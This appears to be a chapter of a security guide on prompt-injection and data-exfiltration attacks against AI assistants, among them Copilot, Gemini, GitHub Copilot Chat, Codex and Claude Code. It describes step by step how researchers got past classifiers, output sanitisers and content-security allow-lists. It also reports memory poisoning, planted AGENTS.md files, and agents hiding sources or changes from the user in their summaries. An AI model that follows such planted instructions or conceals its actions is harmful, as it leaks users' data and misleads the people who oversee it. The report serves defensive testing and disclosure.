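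**Reprompt.** Copilot would not usually open a web address just because a prompt told it to, so Varonis researchers presented the task as a puzzle about a picture. Copilot also removed private information from an address before opening it. According to Varonis' *Reprompt*, this safeguard applied only to the first web request, probably for speed. When the researchers had Copilot make the same request twice, it removed a secret test phrase from the address the first time but sent the phrase the second time.

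The attacker's server could then reply with a further instruction based on what it had already received. If the first answers showed where the victim worked, the next instruction could ask about that. Inspecting the original link would reveal little about what the attacker went on to take. According to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), the stolen data included the target's name, location and details of events from past chats. Closing the chat did not stop the theft. The attack did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

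**SearchLeak.** Five months later Varonis published an attack on the business product, where a single employee's access can include contracts and salary data. The attack in Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) needed three flaws, and each one got the attacker past a different obstacle:

1. The search page treated the text in the address as an instruction. It made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put the subject line of an email into the address of a picture.
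2. Microsoft had software to neutralise markup in Copilot's answers, but the software ran only when an answer was complete. Answers appear on the screen as the model writes them, so the browser had already requested the picture.
3. The page would load pictures only from approved websites, and one of these was Microsoft's own search engine, Bing. Bing has a service that fetches a picture from any address a user supplies. The browser sent its request to Bing, and Bing delivered the stolen subject line to the attacker's server.

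Subject lines can contain login codes, which often stay valid for several minutes, so a thief who acts quickly may get into another of the victim's accounts. Copilot could also reach meeting notes and any indexed company file that the employee had permission to open.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, its highest rating, but it scored 6.5 out of 10, or medium, on CVSS, a common scoring system for software flaws. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* attributes the lower score to the victim having to click, and corrects a press report that the US vulnerability database had scored it at 7.5. EchoLeak, which needs no click, scored 9.3. Employees have good reason to trust a link to a genuine Microsoft page, so needing a click is less of an obstacle for an attacker than it would be with an unfamiliar website. Microsoft's rating therefore seems closer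 to the practical risk.

Fixing any one of the three flaws would have stopped this attack. The third is the easiest for other developers to repeat. If the developer of the sample assistant allows pictures only from a few trusted websites, but one of those sites will fetch an address on request, an attacker can again use it to get data out. Varonis recommends checking the list of approved websites for such services and cleaning the model's output before the browser displays it.

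**CoSnitch.** In the third attack, the address contained a prompt, which would normally fill in the input box and run only when the user pressed Enter. A second, undocumented setting in the address made it run at once. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports that the researchers learned of this setting by asking Copilot why a link could not run a prompt by itself. Copilot kept answering that it was impossible, and in one of its technical explanations it named a setting that it described as disabled. The researchers tried the setting and found that it still worked. Their test was necessary because a model's description of its own software is often unreliable, and Copilot was wrong that the setting was disabled.

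Copilot Personal lets users connect outside accounts such as Gmail and Google Drive. The prompt could make Copilot search these accounts and read whole messages, and in one test Copilot retrieved a password sent by email. To send the data out, the prompt instructed Copilot to summarise a web page whose address contained the stolen text. The attack didn't rely on a flaw in Gmail, since the user had given Copilot permission to read her mail. On the network, the request looked like any other page request from Copilot. Varonis advises people to connect only the accounts they use, which limits what an attack can reach, even through a flaw that nobody has found yet.

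### Memory poisoning

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets the assistant to save the attacker's note in the memory it keeps for later conversations. The note can affect answers for months without further effort by the attacker, whereas the theft in SearchLeak ended once the data was taken.

As part of CoSnitch, Varonis researchers published a web page with hidden instructions and asked Copilot to summarize it. Copilot returned a normal-looking summary and saved the attacker's text to the user's memory. This was an indirect injection, but a prompt in a link could do the same with one click. In one example, the saved text described a particular software vulnerability as posing no risk, so a user who later asked Copilot about it could decide not to fix it.

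Changing a password or logging out does not remove such a note. Varonis calls the change permanent, but a user can delete the note in Copilot's memory settings if she knows to look there. Companies that respond to break-ins by resetting passwords would also need to delete the note.

Memory poisoning harms the employee through the answers she reads, so blocking every route by which data can leave would not protect the sample assistant from it. Saving a note makes a lasting change, so the assistant would still have property C of Meta's Rule of Two. The most direct remedy is to show the user each proposed note and save it only if she agrees. This works best when the assistant saves few notes, because people tend to approve requests without reading them when there are many.

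Companies already use the technique for marketing. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that it found over 50 different such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies put them in links, typically behind a website button that offered to summarise the page with AI. Visitors who clicked got a summary, but the prompt also told their assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

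Unlike the Varonis attacks, which were laboratory demonstrations, these prompts were used by real businesses on their own potential customers. Microsoft counted attempts, not how many assistants saved the notes or how many people later received a biased answer. The practice is a security problem because an outsider secretly alters advice that the user believes to be impartial, even though nobody's data was at stake and some of the companies may have regarded it as a form of search-engine optimisation. A biased restaurant recommendation does little harm, but the same method could affect answers about medicine or investments.

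### What to test

A reviewer can test for all of these weaknesses without attacking anyone. She needs two test accounts with invented data, her own web server that logs each request, and harmless instructions instead of malicious ones.

| Weakness | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked system prompt | Ask for it directly, then as part of a routine task | The reply contains a secret, or a rule that no other software enforces |
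| Wrong answers | Ask ordinary questions about prices, refunds and deadlines | A reply contradicts the company's published policy |
| Unauthorised actions | From one test account, ask for a change to the other | The change goes through without proof of ownership |
| Output that runs as code | Ask for a reply that includes a picture on the test server, then open the conversation on every screen where staff can read it | The server logs a request |
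| Prompts in links | While logged in, open a link that contains a harmless question | The assistant answers before the user has approved the question |
| Data in web requests | Put an invented code in the test mailbox and ask the assistant to include it in an address on the test server | The code appears in the server's log |
| Memory poisoning | Use a link, then a web page, to ask the assistant to remember a harmless fact | In a new conversation, the assistant uses the fact although the user never agreed to save it |

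One refusal is weak evidence that the assistant is safe. Perez and Ribeiro raised their success at prompt leaking eightfold by changing the wording, and the safeguard that Reprompt targeted failed on the second request. The reviewer should therefore vary each test, repeat it and continue it over several turns. She should also run the same tasks without the planted instruction, as *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* did, to check that the result she counts as a failure doesn't also occur without it.

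A reviewer checking for leaks should rely on the server's log, not the screen. In SearchLeak, the finished answer showed only neutralised markup, although the data had already left. The request may also come from another company's server, as it did with Bing, so a reviewer who searches the log only for her own browser's address could miss it.

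## What an incoming message can make an email or calendar assistant do

If an assistant searches its user's inbox, an attacker can send the user an email and wait until they ask the assistant a question. Unlike an attack that uses a crafted link, this doesn't require the victim to click anything, or even to open or notice the email. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in June 2025, worked this way. Microsoft had several safeguards in place, and the researchers explained how they got past each one.

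### EchoLeak

Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The findings became public on 11 June, along with an entry for the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, in the public register of software vulnerabilities.

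Reddy and Gujral describe an attacker who could do little more than email an employee of the target company. He had no account there, so he couldn't question Copilot himself, and he couldn't control when Copilot would read his email. He also couldn't have Copilot email him the data, because it couldn't send email on its own. The employee occasionally used Copilot for ordinary work, such as summarising recent messages.

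If the attack worked, the attacker could steal anything in Copilot's input at that moment. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, lists the chat history, the emails and files Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and her organisation. This is less than the whole mailbox, but Copilot had just collected the documents relevant to the employee's question, and the attacker asked for the most sensitive information in them.

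The attack went through these steps:

1. The employee asks Copilot a work question. Copilot searches her mailbox and files, and the results include the attacker's email. Copilot put text from outside the company into the same input as internal documents, with no firm barrier between them.
2. A classifier, which is software trained to recognise injected instructions, should stop the email before it reaches the model. It failed because the instructions read like requests to the employee herself and never mentioned an AI system.
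3. The model follows the instructions and writes the sensitive information into the web address of a picture. Microsoft's software removed outside links and pictures from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only the most common way of writing them. The researchers used another valid notation, which the software missed.
4. The browser tries to load the picture. Copilot's page had a content security policy, a list of the websites from which the browser may load pictures. The attacker's server was not on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and one Teams service would fetch any address it received. The browser sent its request to Teams, which passed the data on to the attacker's server.
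5. The employee reads the answer. Copilot normally names the documents it has used, which might have led her to the strange email. The attacker's instructions included a request to leave the email out, supposedly for compliance reasons.

Each safeguard would have stopped a cruder attack, and the content security policy took the researchers considerable effort to bypass. Their first version required the victim to click a link. When they switched to a picture, the policy blocked it, so they searched the roughly 30 approved websites for one that would relay a request. They found a service in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, which the Teams service didn't require.

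Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft later removed embedded pictures and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content. They add that the company reportedly let customers keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. Such an option would also protect the sample assistant's user, but it would stop the assistant from answering her question about the supplier's late order.

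Ravia calls the attack an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source made the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to a program with few privileges getting a more privileged program to open files for it, which is Hardy's confused deputy again. He thinks a defence should check whether an email makes the model use data from outside it, because the wording of an attack can vary without limit. But honest emails can also require outside data, such as when a supplier asks an employee for an order number, so the defence has to distinguish these requests from attacks. Ravia's company sells software that it says can do this.

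Reddy and Gujral claim too much when they describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection used to steal data from a working product. Willison's list of data-theft cases begins in April 2023, and EchoLeak was also a demonstration by researchers. Ravia makes the narrower, more defensible claim that in earlier attacks, either the user had to point the chatbot to the hostile material or the attacker could take only limited data.

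### Why the two severity scores differ

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical (Lutra Security, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025). The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, which counts only as high (Aqua Security, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025).

Both scores come from the same formula, which combines a short list of judgements about a flaw. Microsoft and the NVD agreed that the attacker could work remotely, without difficulty, without an account and without any action by the victim. They also agreed that the loss of confidentiality was high. They differed on two entries:

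| Entry | Microsoft | NVD | Effect of Microsoft's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: does the harm extend beyond the faulty component? | Yes | No | Raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6 |
| Integrity: can the attacker alter information? | Slightly | No | Raises it from 8.6 to 9.3 |

Microsoft's entries fit the attack better. The fault was in Copilot, but the stolen data came from mailboxes and file stores with their own access controls. The attacker also altered Copilot's answer, though only by adding a picture and omitting the source.

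Neither score reflects how often the attack would succeed. Microsoft and the NVD both rated it easy to carry out, even though it could work only if Copilot selected the attacker's email from everything else in the mailbox.

### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the research group became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with an incoming email, without the user clicking anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the group had used AI agents to write and test hostile prompts.

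All three attacks began much as EchoLeak had, but they differed in how they extracted the data. Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed it when the researchers presented it as a routine business requirement, as Cato explains in a quote in TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Microsoft's injection classifier again failed to stop the email.

Copilot put the data into the address of a picture, and Bing fetched that address when the browser loaded the answer. EchoLeak sent data out the same way, but through Teams instead of Bing. TechRadar names Teams as the relay for the newer attack too, whereas Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* both name Bing. TechRadar also says the content security policy came after EchoLeak, but Ravia's group had to get past that policy in 2025, and the list he published already included Bing.

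SearchLeak had relayed data through Bing's "Search by Image" feature, according to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, so Microsoft had a recent warning about Bing. Cato reported its own Bing attack after Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak, so the fix evidently did not close every way to relay data through Bing.

**Links in saved files.** Copilot wrote a link containing the data into a document and saved it to the company's file storage. Microsoft's background software then processed the document and opened the link. The researchers made this work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Punto Informatico notes that the data could leave even after the chat had ended. The browser's list of approved websites didn't block the request, because it came from one of Microsoft's servers. The sample assistant's inventory includes this exit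 in its row for saved drafts and files.

Copilot's code interpreter can run small programs in an environment that should have no outside connection, but the researchers found that code running there could send data to an external server.

Each of these attacks worked on its own. The researchers said an attacker could combine them, but they did not demonstrate all three together.

According to Punto Informatico, the researchers reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine dates the fixes to 17 September for the code interpreter (CVE-2026-78501), 11 November for saved files (CVE-2026-124132) and 15 November for Bing (CVE-2026-124115). Microsoft scored the code interpreter flaw at 8.6. When Infosecurity Magazine published, the other two flaws had reserved CVE numbers but no public record, so a customer who relied on the CVE register would not have known about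 them.

About eighteen months separate the two disclosures:

| | EchoLeak, June 2025 | ReLeak, December 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | One email from outside | One email from outside | Nothing |
| Victim's part | Asks Copilot an ordinary question | Asks Copilot an ordinary question | Nothing |
| Injection classifier | Missed instructions phrased as requests to the employee | Missed instructions phrased as business requirements | The disguise |
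| Relay for pictures | Teams | Bing | The service, but not the weakness |
| Other exits | A link that the victim had to click | Saved files and the code interpreter | Two exits that needed no browser |
| Time from report to fix | About four months | About one to three and a half months | Somewhat faster |
| Known victims | None | None | Nothing |

Microsoft's fixes closed particular routes for sending data out, but the model could still treat a stranger's text as an instruction. Copilot could also create files and run code, which gave the attacker more routes. Running code belongs to L3 on the autonomy scale, where a system carries out actions itself. An employee who only wanted an answer about her email might not realise that Copilot could run code, and in the ReLeak attacks it did not ask for the user's approval.

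Cato, which sells AI security, concluded that Microsoft had made too little progress since EchoLeak. Its three working attacks show that attackers could still mislead Copilot, but not whether doing so had become harder. Measuring that would require running the same set of attacks against the earlier and later versions of Copilot and comparing how often they succeeded.

### What the lack of known victims shows

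Nobody has reported that criminals used EchoLeak or ReLeak against a customer. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak affected no customers. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces an entry by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that lists its exploitation as "none". Cato says only that it is not aware of any customers affected by ReLeak.

These statements are not equally strong evidence. Cato can't see its competitors' customers' systems or Microsoft's servers, so it would probably not learn of a theft unless a victim told it. CISA made its entry on 14 June 2025, three days after the disclosure, which left little time for evidence to appear. Microsoft was much better placed to know, because it ran the mail system, Copilot and the Teams service that relayed the data. But Ravia does not say how Microsoft checked or how far back it looked.

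Victims would have had little reason to report an attack. The email contained no malicious software and looked like office correspondence. At most, the employee might have seen a broken picture in an otherwise normal answer. A company monitoring its network would have seen a request to Microsoft Teams, which would be unlikely to raise suspicion in an office that uses Teams all day.

The absence of reports therefore makes a large campaign unlikely, since Microsoft could have noticed thousands of similar emails or a surge of requests through Teams. It is much weaker evidence against a careful thief who picked a few companies. It is also of little use for predicting future attacks, although people already plant hostile instructions on public web pages. CISA's entry classifies EchoLeak as automatable, so an attacker who had found it before Microsoft's fix could have tried it on many companies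 with little extra effort.

### Getting the message selected

An attacker may also fail because the search leaves his email out of the model's input.

Many retrieval systems choose messages with an embedding model, a program that turns a passage into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. If *q* is the embedding of the user's request and *p* that of a passage, the system can compare them by cosine similarity:

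sim(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

This measure treats each list as an arrow and scores how closely the two arrows align, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. The system takes the few passages with the highest scores, so the attacker's email has to score higher than almost every genuine message on the subject.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, argued that most earlier tests had avoided this problem. In some, the user asked about her latest email, which the testers had made sure was the hostile one. Others used a collection that contained only the hostile document. Chang and colleagues used 11 standard collections for testing search engines, with material such as news, finance and scientific abstracts. One holds 8.8 million documents. Their attacker could add one text to a collection but could not see the rest. When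 they asked natural questions, the search never returned a hostile text that they had not specially prepared.

They then split the hostile text into a short trigger fragment, which served only to raise the similarity score, and an attack fragment after it, which contained the instructions. The attacker did not know the embedding model's inner workings but, like any paying customer, could submit texts and get their embeddings back.

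Chang and colleagues looked for the best trigger with the cross-entropy method, a general technique for searching very large sets of possibilities, because trying every combination of words would take far too long. Their program generated a batch of random triggers, measured how close each brought the text to the expected question, and kept the highest scorers. It then made the next batch more like those and repeated the process. A trigger of about ten tokens could be enough. Across eight embedding models, retrieval returned the prepared text nearly every time, and with OpenAI's models the cost was as little as 21 US cents per question.

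They also tested complete attacks. In one, a user asked for a summary of emails on a common subject that many genuine messages already covered. In roughly 80% of trials, a single hostile email got a group of cooperating agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o to run a program that stole SSH keys, which are files used to log in to other computers. These agents could run code, so the figure doesn't apply to an assistant that can only read and answer.

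The retrieval result is more relevant to ordinary assistants, but the attacker has to prepare each trigger for a particular question, so he must predict what the employee will ask. He also needs access to the embedding model her assistant uses, or one that behaves like it. Chang and colleagues tested several defences against retrieval of the hostile text, but adapted versions of their attack could get past them.

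Ravia's group had less information when it attacked Copilot, because Microsoft does not publish the details of its search engine. The group considered making many copies of a text, each with small changes, so that their embeddings would differ widely. In a trial with one of OpenAI's embedding models, random character changes lowered a text's similarity to its original to as little as 0.7, below the score for two phrases on unrelated subjects. But the group could not plan such changes properly without knowing which model Copilot used.

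They chose a simpler method and sent one very long email, which a search engine would cut into sections. Each section had a heading on a subject that employees often ask about, such as parental or sick leave, and repeated the same instructions. Copilot retrieved the email when answering questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate. This is consistent with Chang and colleagues' finding that unprepared text never appeared, because the headings acted as triggers. A company's mailbox may also contain far fewer competing messages than a collection of millions.

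For some requests, the attacker doesn't have to go to this trouble. If an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant may select messages by date, and any email that arrived that morning qualifies. People often ask email assistants for such summaries, so a reviewer of the sample assistant should test them as well as questions about a subject. Both are needed because, as Chang and colleagues rightly say, a test with a summary request can't show whether an attack would work with other questions.

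### Calendar invitations

Calendars make the attacker's task even easier. Users usually ask about a particular day or week, and the attacker chooses the date of the invitation, so he can predict which questions will lead the assistant to read it. Many calendars also add an invitation before the recipient accepts it.

*Invitation Is All You Need* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, August 2025) demonstrates 14 attack scenarios against Google's assistant Gemini, using instructions hidden in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. When a user asked about her schedule, Gemini read the hostile invitation along with her real appointments. Depending on the instructions, it could then delete events, open web pages or operate connected devices in her home, including the lights and boiler.

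In some scenarios, the instructions made Gemini wait to act until the user typed an ordinary reply, such as "thanks". This delay helped the attack get past protections against acting directly on retrieved text. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical, based on their own assessment of likelihood and harm, not on how often attacks succeeded. Google added further protections after the researchers reported their findings.

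Gemini acted only after the user had written to it. The attacks were dangerous because Google had connected it to so many other services. A calendar assistant without access to the boiler could not have changed the heating, even if it had read the same invitation.

In January 2026 the security company Miggo published another attack on Gemini, one that steals data. The attacker put instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. When the user later asked Gemini whether she was free on a certain day, Gemini checked her events, created a new one and wrote a summary of her private meetings in its description. It then gave her a harmless answer about her availability. Many companies' calendar settings would let the attacker see the new event and read the summary. Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it.

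The data leaked through the new calendar event. Gemini did not have to put it in a web address, so neither blocking external images nor keeping a perfect list of approved websites would have helped. Whether an event can leak data depends on who can see the calendar, and the person who sets those permissions may never have considered the assistant.

If the developer of the sample assistant lets it create events, the reviewer should add the calendar to the list of exits and record who can read it. The reviewer should do the same for any other shared place where the assistant can write, such as a team's task list. Before saving an event, the host application could show the employee the full description and the names of everyone who will be able to see it. Asking the employee to approve only "New meeting, Saturday" would not be enough, because in Miggo's attack the stolen information was in the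 description.

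## What a prepared repository can make a code assistant do

A code assistant may read a great deal of text written by strangers, such as free libraries, projects copied from public websites and bug reports. At L0 and L1 of the autonomy scale, the main danger is that the developer accepts a bad suggestion. At L2 the assistant reads the whole project, so an attacker can plant text there and may also get data out. From L3 the assistant runs commands, and an attacker may have supplied one of them.

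### Insecure suggestions

A tool that suggests code can weaken a program without any attack, because some of its suggestions are insecure. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, asked people to solve security-related programming tasks and gave only some participants an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

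The study dates from November 2022, and code assistants have changed enormously since then. Its finding about confidence may be less outdated than its finding about code, because it concerns people's judgement, which is the main safeguard at L0 and L1.

Some developers accept generated code with limited inspection, a style of programming that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named "vibe coding" in February 2025. Jha and colleagues write that people with little programming experience now publish complete applications this way and may struggle to spot a vulnerability even if they look.

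In one cited audit, which covered 200 applications built this way, over nine in ten had a security flaw. The figure is recent, but it counts applications, not suggestions. An application contains so much code that a small share of insecure suggestions could produce the same result. The figure alone also doesn't show whether programmers working by hand would have done better.

### Packages that do not exist

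Most programs rely on packages, bundles of ready-made code that anyone can download from a public registry. The main registries are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A developer installs a package with a command that includes its name, and a code assistant often suggests that name. Because the model predicts plausible text, it sometimes suggests a package that has never existed.

Normally the installation fails and the developer loses a minute. But anyone can register an unused name, which makes the following attack possible:

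1. The attacker asks popular models a large number of programming questions and notes which invented package names come up often.
2. He registers some of those names and uploads malicious code under them.
3. A developer asks her assistant a similar question, gets one of the names and installs the package.

Security researchers call this "slopsquatting". The attacker never puts any text into the developer's assistant, so a defence against prompt injection would not detect the attack.

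The main study of invented package names is *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen and colleagues, 2025). *PackMonitor* (2026) reports that the study covered 16 models, around 40,000 programming questions and more than a million recommended packages. Of those packages, 19.7% did not exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, which anyone can download and run. Together the models invented over 205,000 different names, which gives an attacker many to choose from.

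The rate was even higher in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (August 2026), where eight models invented an average of 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended. The eight included very small open models, one of which invented nearly half of the roughly 100,000 packages it named, so the average is weak evidence about leading commercial products. Retrieval reduced the rate to 11.5%, but some other techniques raised it.

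The measured rate also depends on how invented packages are counted. A test that mistook modules in Python's standard library, which needs no installation, for invented packages would have reported 32.3% instead of 24.7%. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), which extends this research to Rust, notes that earlier studies found that rates vary with the model, its size and the programming language. A company therefore can't infer its own risk from a published average.

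Developers install packages under names that models have invented. In 2023 the security researcher Bar Lanyado uploaded an empty package under one such name, and it received over 30,000 downloads in three months. The name also appeared in the installation instructions for an Alibaba research project. As of July 2026, however, there was no reported case of criminals using slopsquatting in an attack.

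Many websites now publish llms.txt files, which help AI agents navigate them. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers examined 6,214 domains belonging to large companies and found 120 whose llms.txt files referred to packages or domain names that nobody had registered. Some of these names may have come from a model, but others could be typos or the old names of renamed packages.

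The researchers registered several of the names and uploaded harmless code that contacted their server when it ran. Within an hour, a computer at a Fortune 500 company had installed one of the packages, and a few dozen more installations followed. The agents that installed the packages included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu* adds that someone else had registered a name from the software company Clerk's documentation and used it to distribute real malware. Clerk has corrected its file, and nobody knows whether the malware infected anyone.

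Before installing a suggested package, a developer has to find out who published it and whether it is the package she needs. Checking that it exists is not enough, because an attacker may have registered it. An agent with permission to install packages may skip checking the publisher and whether the package is the right one.

### A whole project as input

A repository holds a project's files and the history of their changes. Many repositories are public and hosted on the website GitHub. On a public repository there, a stranger can usually report a problem by opening an issue and propose a change to the code by opening a pull request.

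An L2 assistant may read all of this, along with the project's configuration and error messages. A source code comment written by an outside contributor is untrusted content, even in the developer's own project.

Attackers could use such text to exploit CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, which answers questions about code on GitHub's website. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reports that Omer Mayraz, of the security company Legit Security, used CamoLeak to extract cloud access keys and descriptions of unpatched software flaws from private repositories.

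Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how Mayraz opened a pull request with instructions for Copilot in a hidden comment. GitHub officially supports such comments, which don't appear on the page. The repository's owner received the usual notification, without the hidden text. When another user asked Copilot to explain the pull request, Copilot read the comment and followed its instructions. Copilot had that user's permissions, so it could open private repositories that an attacker could not.

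Getting the data out was harder. Mayraz first had Copilot put an encoded copy of a private file into a link, but the victim would have had to click it. An image would load without a click, but GitHub's content security policy allowed images only from GitHub's own addresses.

GitHub shows outside pictures through a relay called Camo. When someone saves a page containing such a picture, GitHub replaces its address with a Camo address that includes a cryptographic signature. Camo fetches a picture only if the signature is valid, which makes it much stricter than the Teams relay in EchoLeak, which would fetch any address. Copilot could not produce a valid signature, so Camo would not fetch a new address that Copilot had written stolen text into.

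Mayraz solved this by collecting the signatures in advance. He had GitHub sign a separate image address on his own server for each letter and symbol, then put the full set in the hidden comment. He instructed Copilot to spell out the private text as a row of these images. Each image was a single transparent pixel, so the victim saw nothing unusual, but the order of the requests to his server revealed the text.

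GitHub had signed every address used in the attack. The choice and order of the addresses carried the data out, so a reviewer who checked only whether an attacker could add text to an address would miss the leak. Even a fixed list of approved images can leak data if the model chooses which ones to display and an outsider can see the requests.

Legit Security gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.6. Mayraz found it in June 2025, and GitHub fixed it by 14 August by turning off all images in Copilot Chat. Willison recounts in *GitHub Copilot Chat* that GitHub had responded to an earlier leak in the product by blocking images from untrusted domains. The later fix did more to stop data leaking through images, but Legit Security doesn't mention any change to how Copilot treated hidden comments. In one of Mayraz's tests, a hidden comment made Copilot recommend a malicious package to another user, which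 doesn't require sending any data out.

OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), which collects press reports from the disclosure on 8 October 2025, classifies the flaw as an incident with "realized harm". But Legit Security describes only a demonstration, using its own private repository.

### Instruction files

A model should ignore instructions hidden in a pull request, but it is supposed to follow those in certain repository files. Developers write these plain-text files to tell an assistant how to test the project, which code style to use and which tools to prefer. Many products read a file called AGENTS.md, and Anthropic's Claude Code has an equivalent called CLAUDE.md.

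An attacker who can write to such a file has less need to disguise his text. Training a model to disregard instructions in retrieved documents may not help, because the host application presents this file as guidance. Prompt Security's *When your repo starts talking* points out that the chat in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, automatically includes AGENTS.md in the model's input. Anyone who prepares a repository can therefore redefine the assistant's task for whoever opens it. In Prompt Security's demonstration, an AGENTS.md file made an agent email internal data outside the organisation.

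Checking a project's AGENTS.md when the project arrives may not be enough, because a library can write a new one during installation. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a malicious library that the company's own security testers wrote for a simple program. During installation, the library checked whether it was running inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and if so wrote a new AGENTS.md. Codex then followed the file's instructions to add a five-minute delay to the program and leave the change out of its summary. A developer who read only the summary would have approved the delay without knowing about it.

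### From a suggestion to an action

Suppose a repository contains an AGENTS.md that presents the installation of a malicious package as a routine project rule. What happens next depends largely on the autonomy level:

| Level | What the assistant may do | What can still stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Suggests the package, if the developer has pasted in the file | She has to copy the command and run it |
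| L2 | Reads the file with the project and proposes adding the package | She sees the proposed change and can reject it |
| L3 | Tries to run the installation command | An approval prompt or a sandbox, if she has left them on |
| L4 | Installs the package and continues with the task | A sandbox; otherwise nobody looks until the work is finished |

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. The difference between L2 and L3 is smaller than the table suggests, because a developer who accepts the L2 proposal will install the package herself the next time she builds the project. But she has a chance to notice the unfamiliar name first, while at L3 the malicious code may run before she has seen any result.

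Tests with other project files show that agents often carry out planted instructions. A README introduces a repository and usually explains how to install the software. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* describes tests in which an extra step added to a README, disguised as routine setup, made agents send sensitive data to an outside server in up to 85% of cases.

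Attackers can also use issues. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises a benchmark in which researchers at Concordia University turned six issues from two real projects into 696 hostile versions. The attack success rate was 79%. Because all the versions come from the same six issues, they cover less variety than 696 unrelated issues would.

### Forever Security's tests

On 22 October 2026 the security company Forever Security published *Markdown Is the New Executable*, a report on a poisoned instruction file found on a customer's computer. The company's software had stopped the customer's coding agent from installing a malicious npm package called function-color. Help Net Security reported in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) that the instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, and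 that nobody knew how the file had got there.

Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, suspect a website as the source of the file. A web page can often save a file to Downloads without a click, although Playtech's *Un simplu fișier descărcat de pe internet poate transforma ChatGPT Codex* notes that this depends on the browser and its settings. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but they don't ask about a text file. If someone then starts a coding agent in Downloads, the agent treats the folder as its project and reads the file.

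The researchers tested the customer's file on Codex. The user had to start Codex in Downloads and give it a task of any kind. Codex also had to treat the folder as trusted, which it does once the user has worked there. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex changed its own settings and ran the attacker's code before starting on the task. Most tests used a harmless substitute that opened the calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine.

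The instruction file was unusually long, at 13 kilobytes, and read like dull engineering guidelines. Its length and tone helped the attack, since Codex refused a short request to install the package. The new settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would run the attacker's command, in any project.

Claude Code was harder to mislead and required a different attack. In a CLAUDE.md file, the researchers asked it to save a small settings change, supposedly for a company's internal gateway. The change sent Claude Code's requests to the attacker's server instead of Anthropic's. Claude Code normally asks the user to approve such a change and often refuses one that looks wrong, but the change went through in about 50% of tests.

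Each request included the login token that keeps the user signed in. The researchers used a captured token to take over the account. The attacker's server could also pose as the model and send commands, which Claude Code would run the next time it started in that folder. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers got code to run in the same session by having Claude Code start a helper agent.

The two headline figures measure different things, so they do not show how much safer one product is than the other. The Codex figure is for running the attacker's code, while the 50% for Claude Code is for changing a setting. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the whole attack on Claude Code succeeded about half the time, but this is doubtful because the rate for running code immediately was a fifth.

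About half the customers of Forever, a security company, run a coding agent in their Downloads folder at least sometimes. Clubic reports that Claude Code had started from that folder more than 1,300 times on their computers. These customers may not be typical, and Forever has an interest in the problem because its product monitors agents. Still, the habit is understandable, because people often ask an agent to sort or analyse files they have just downloaded.

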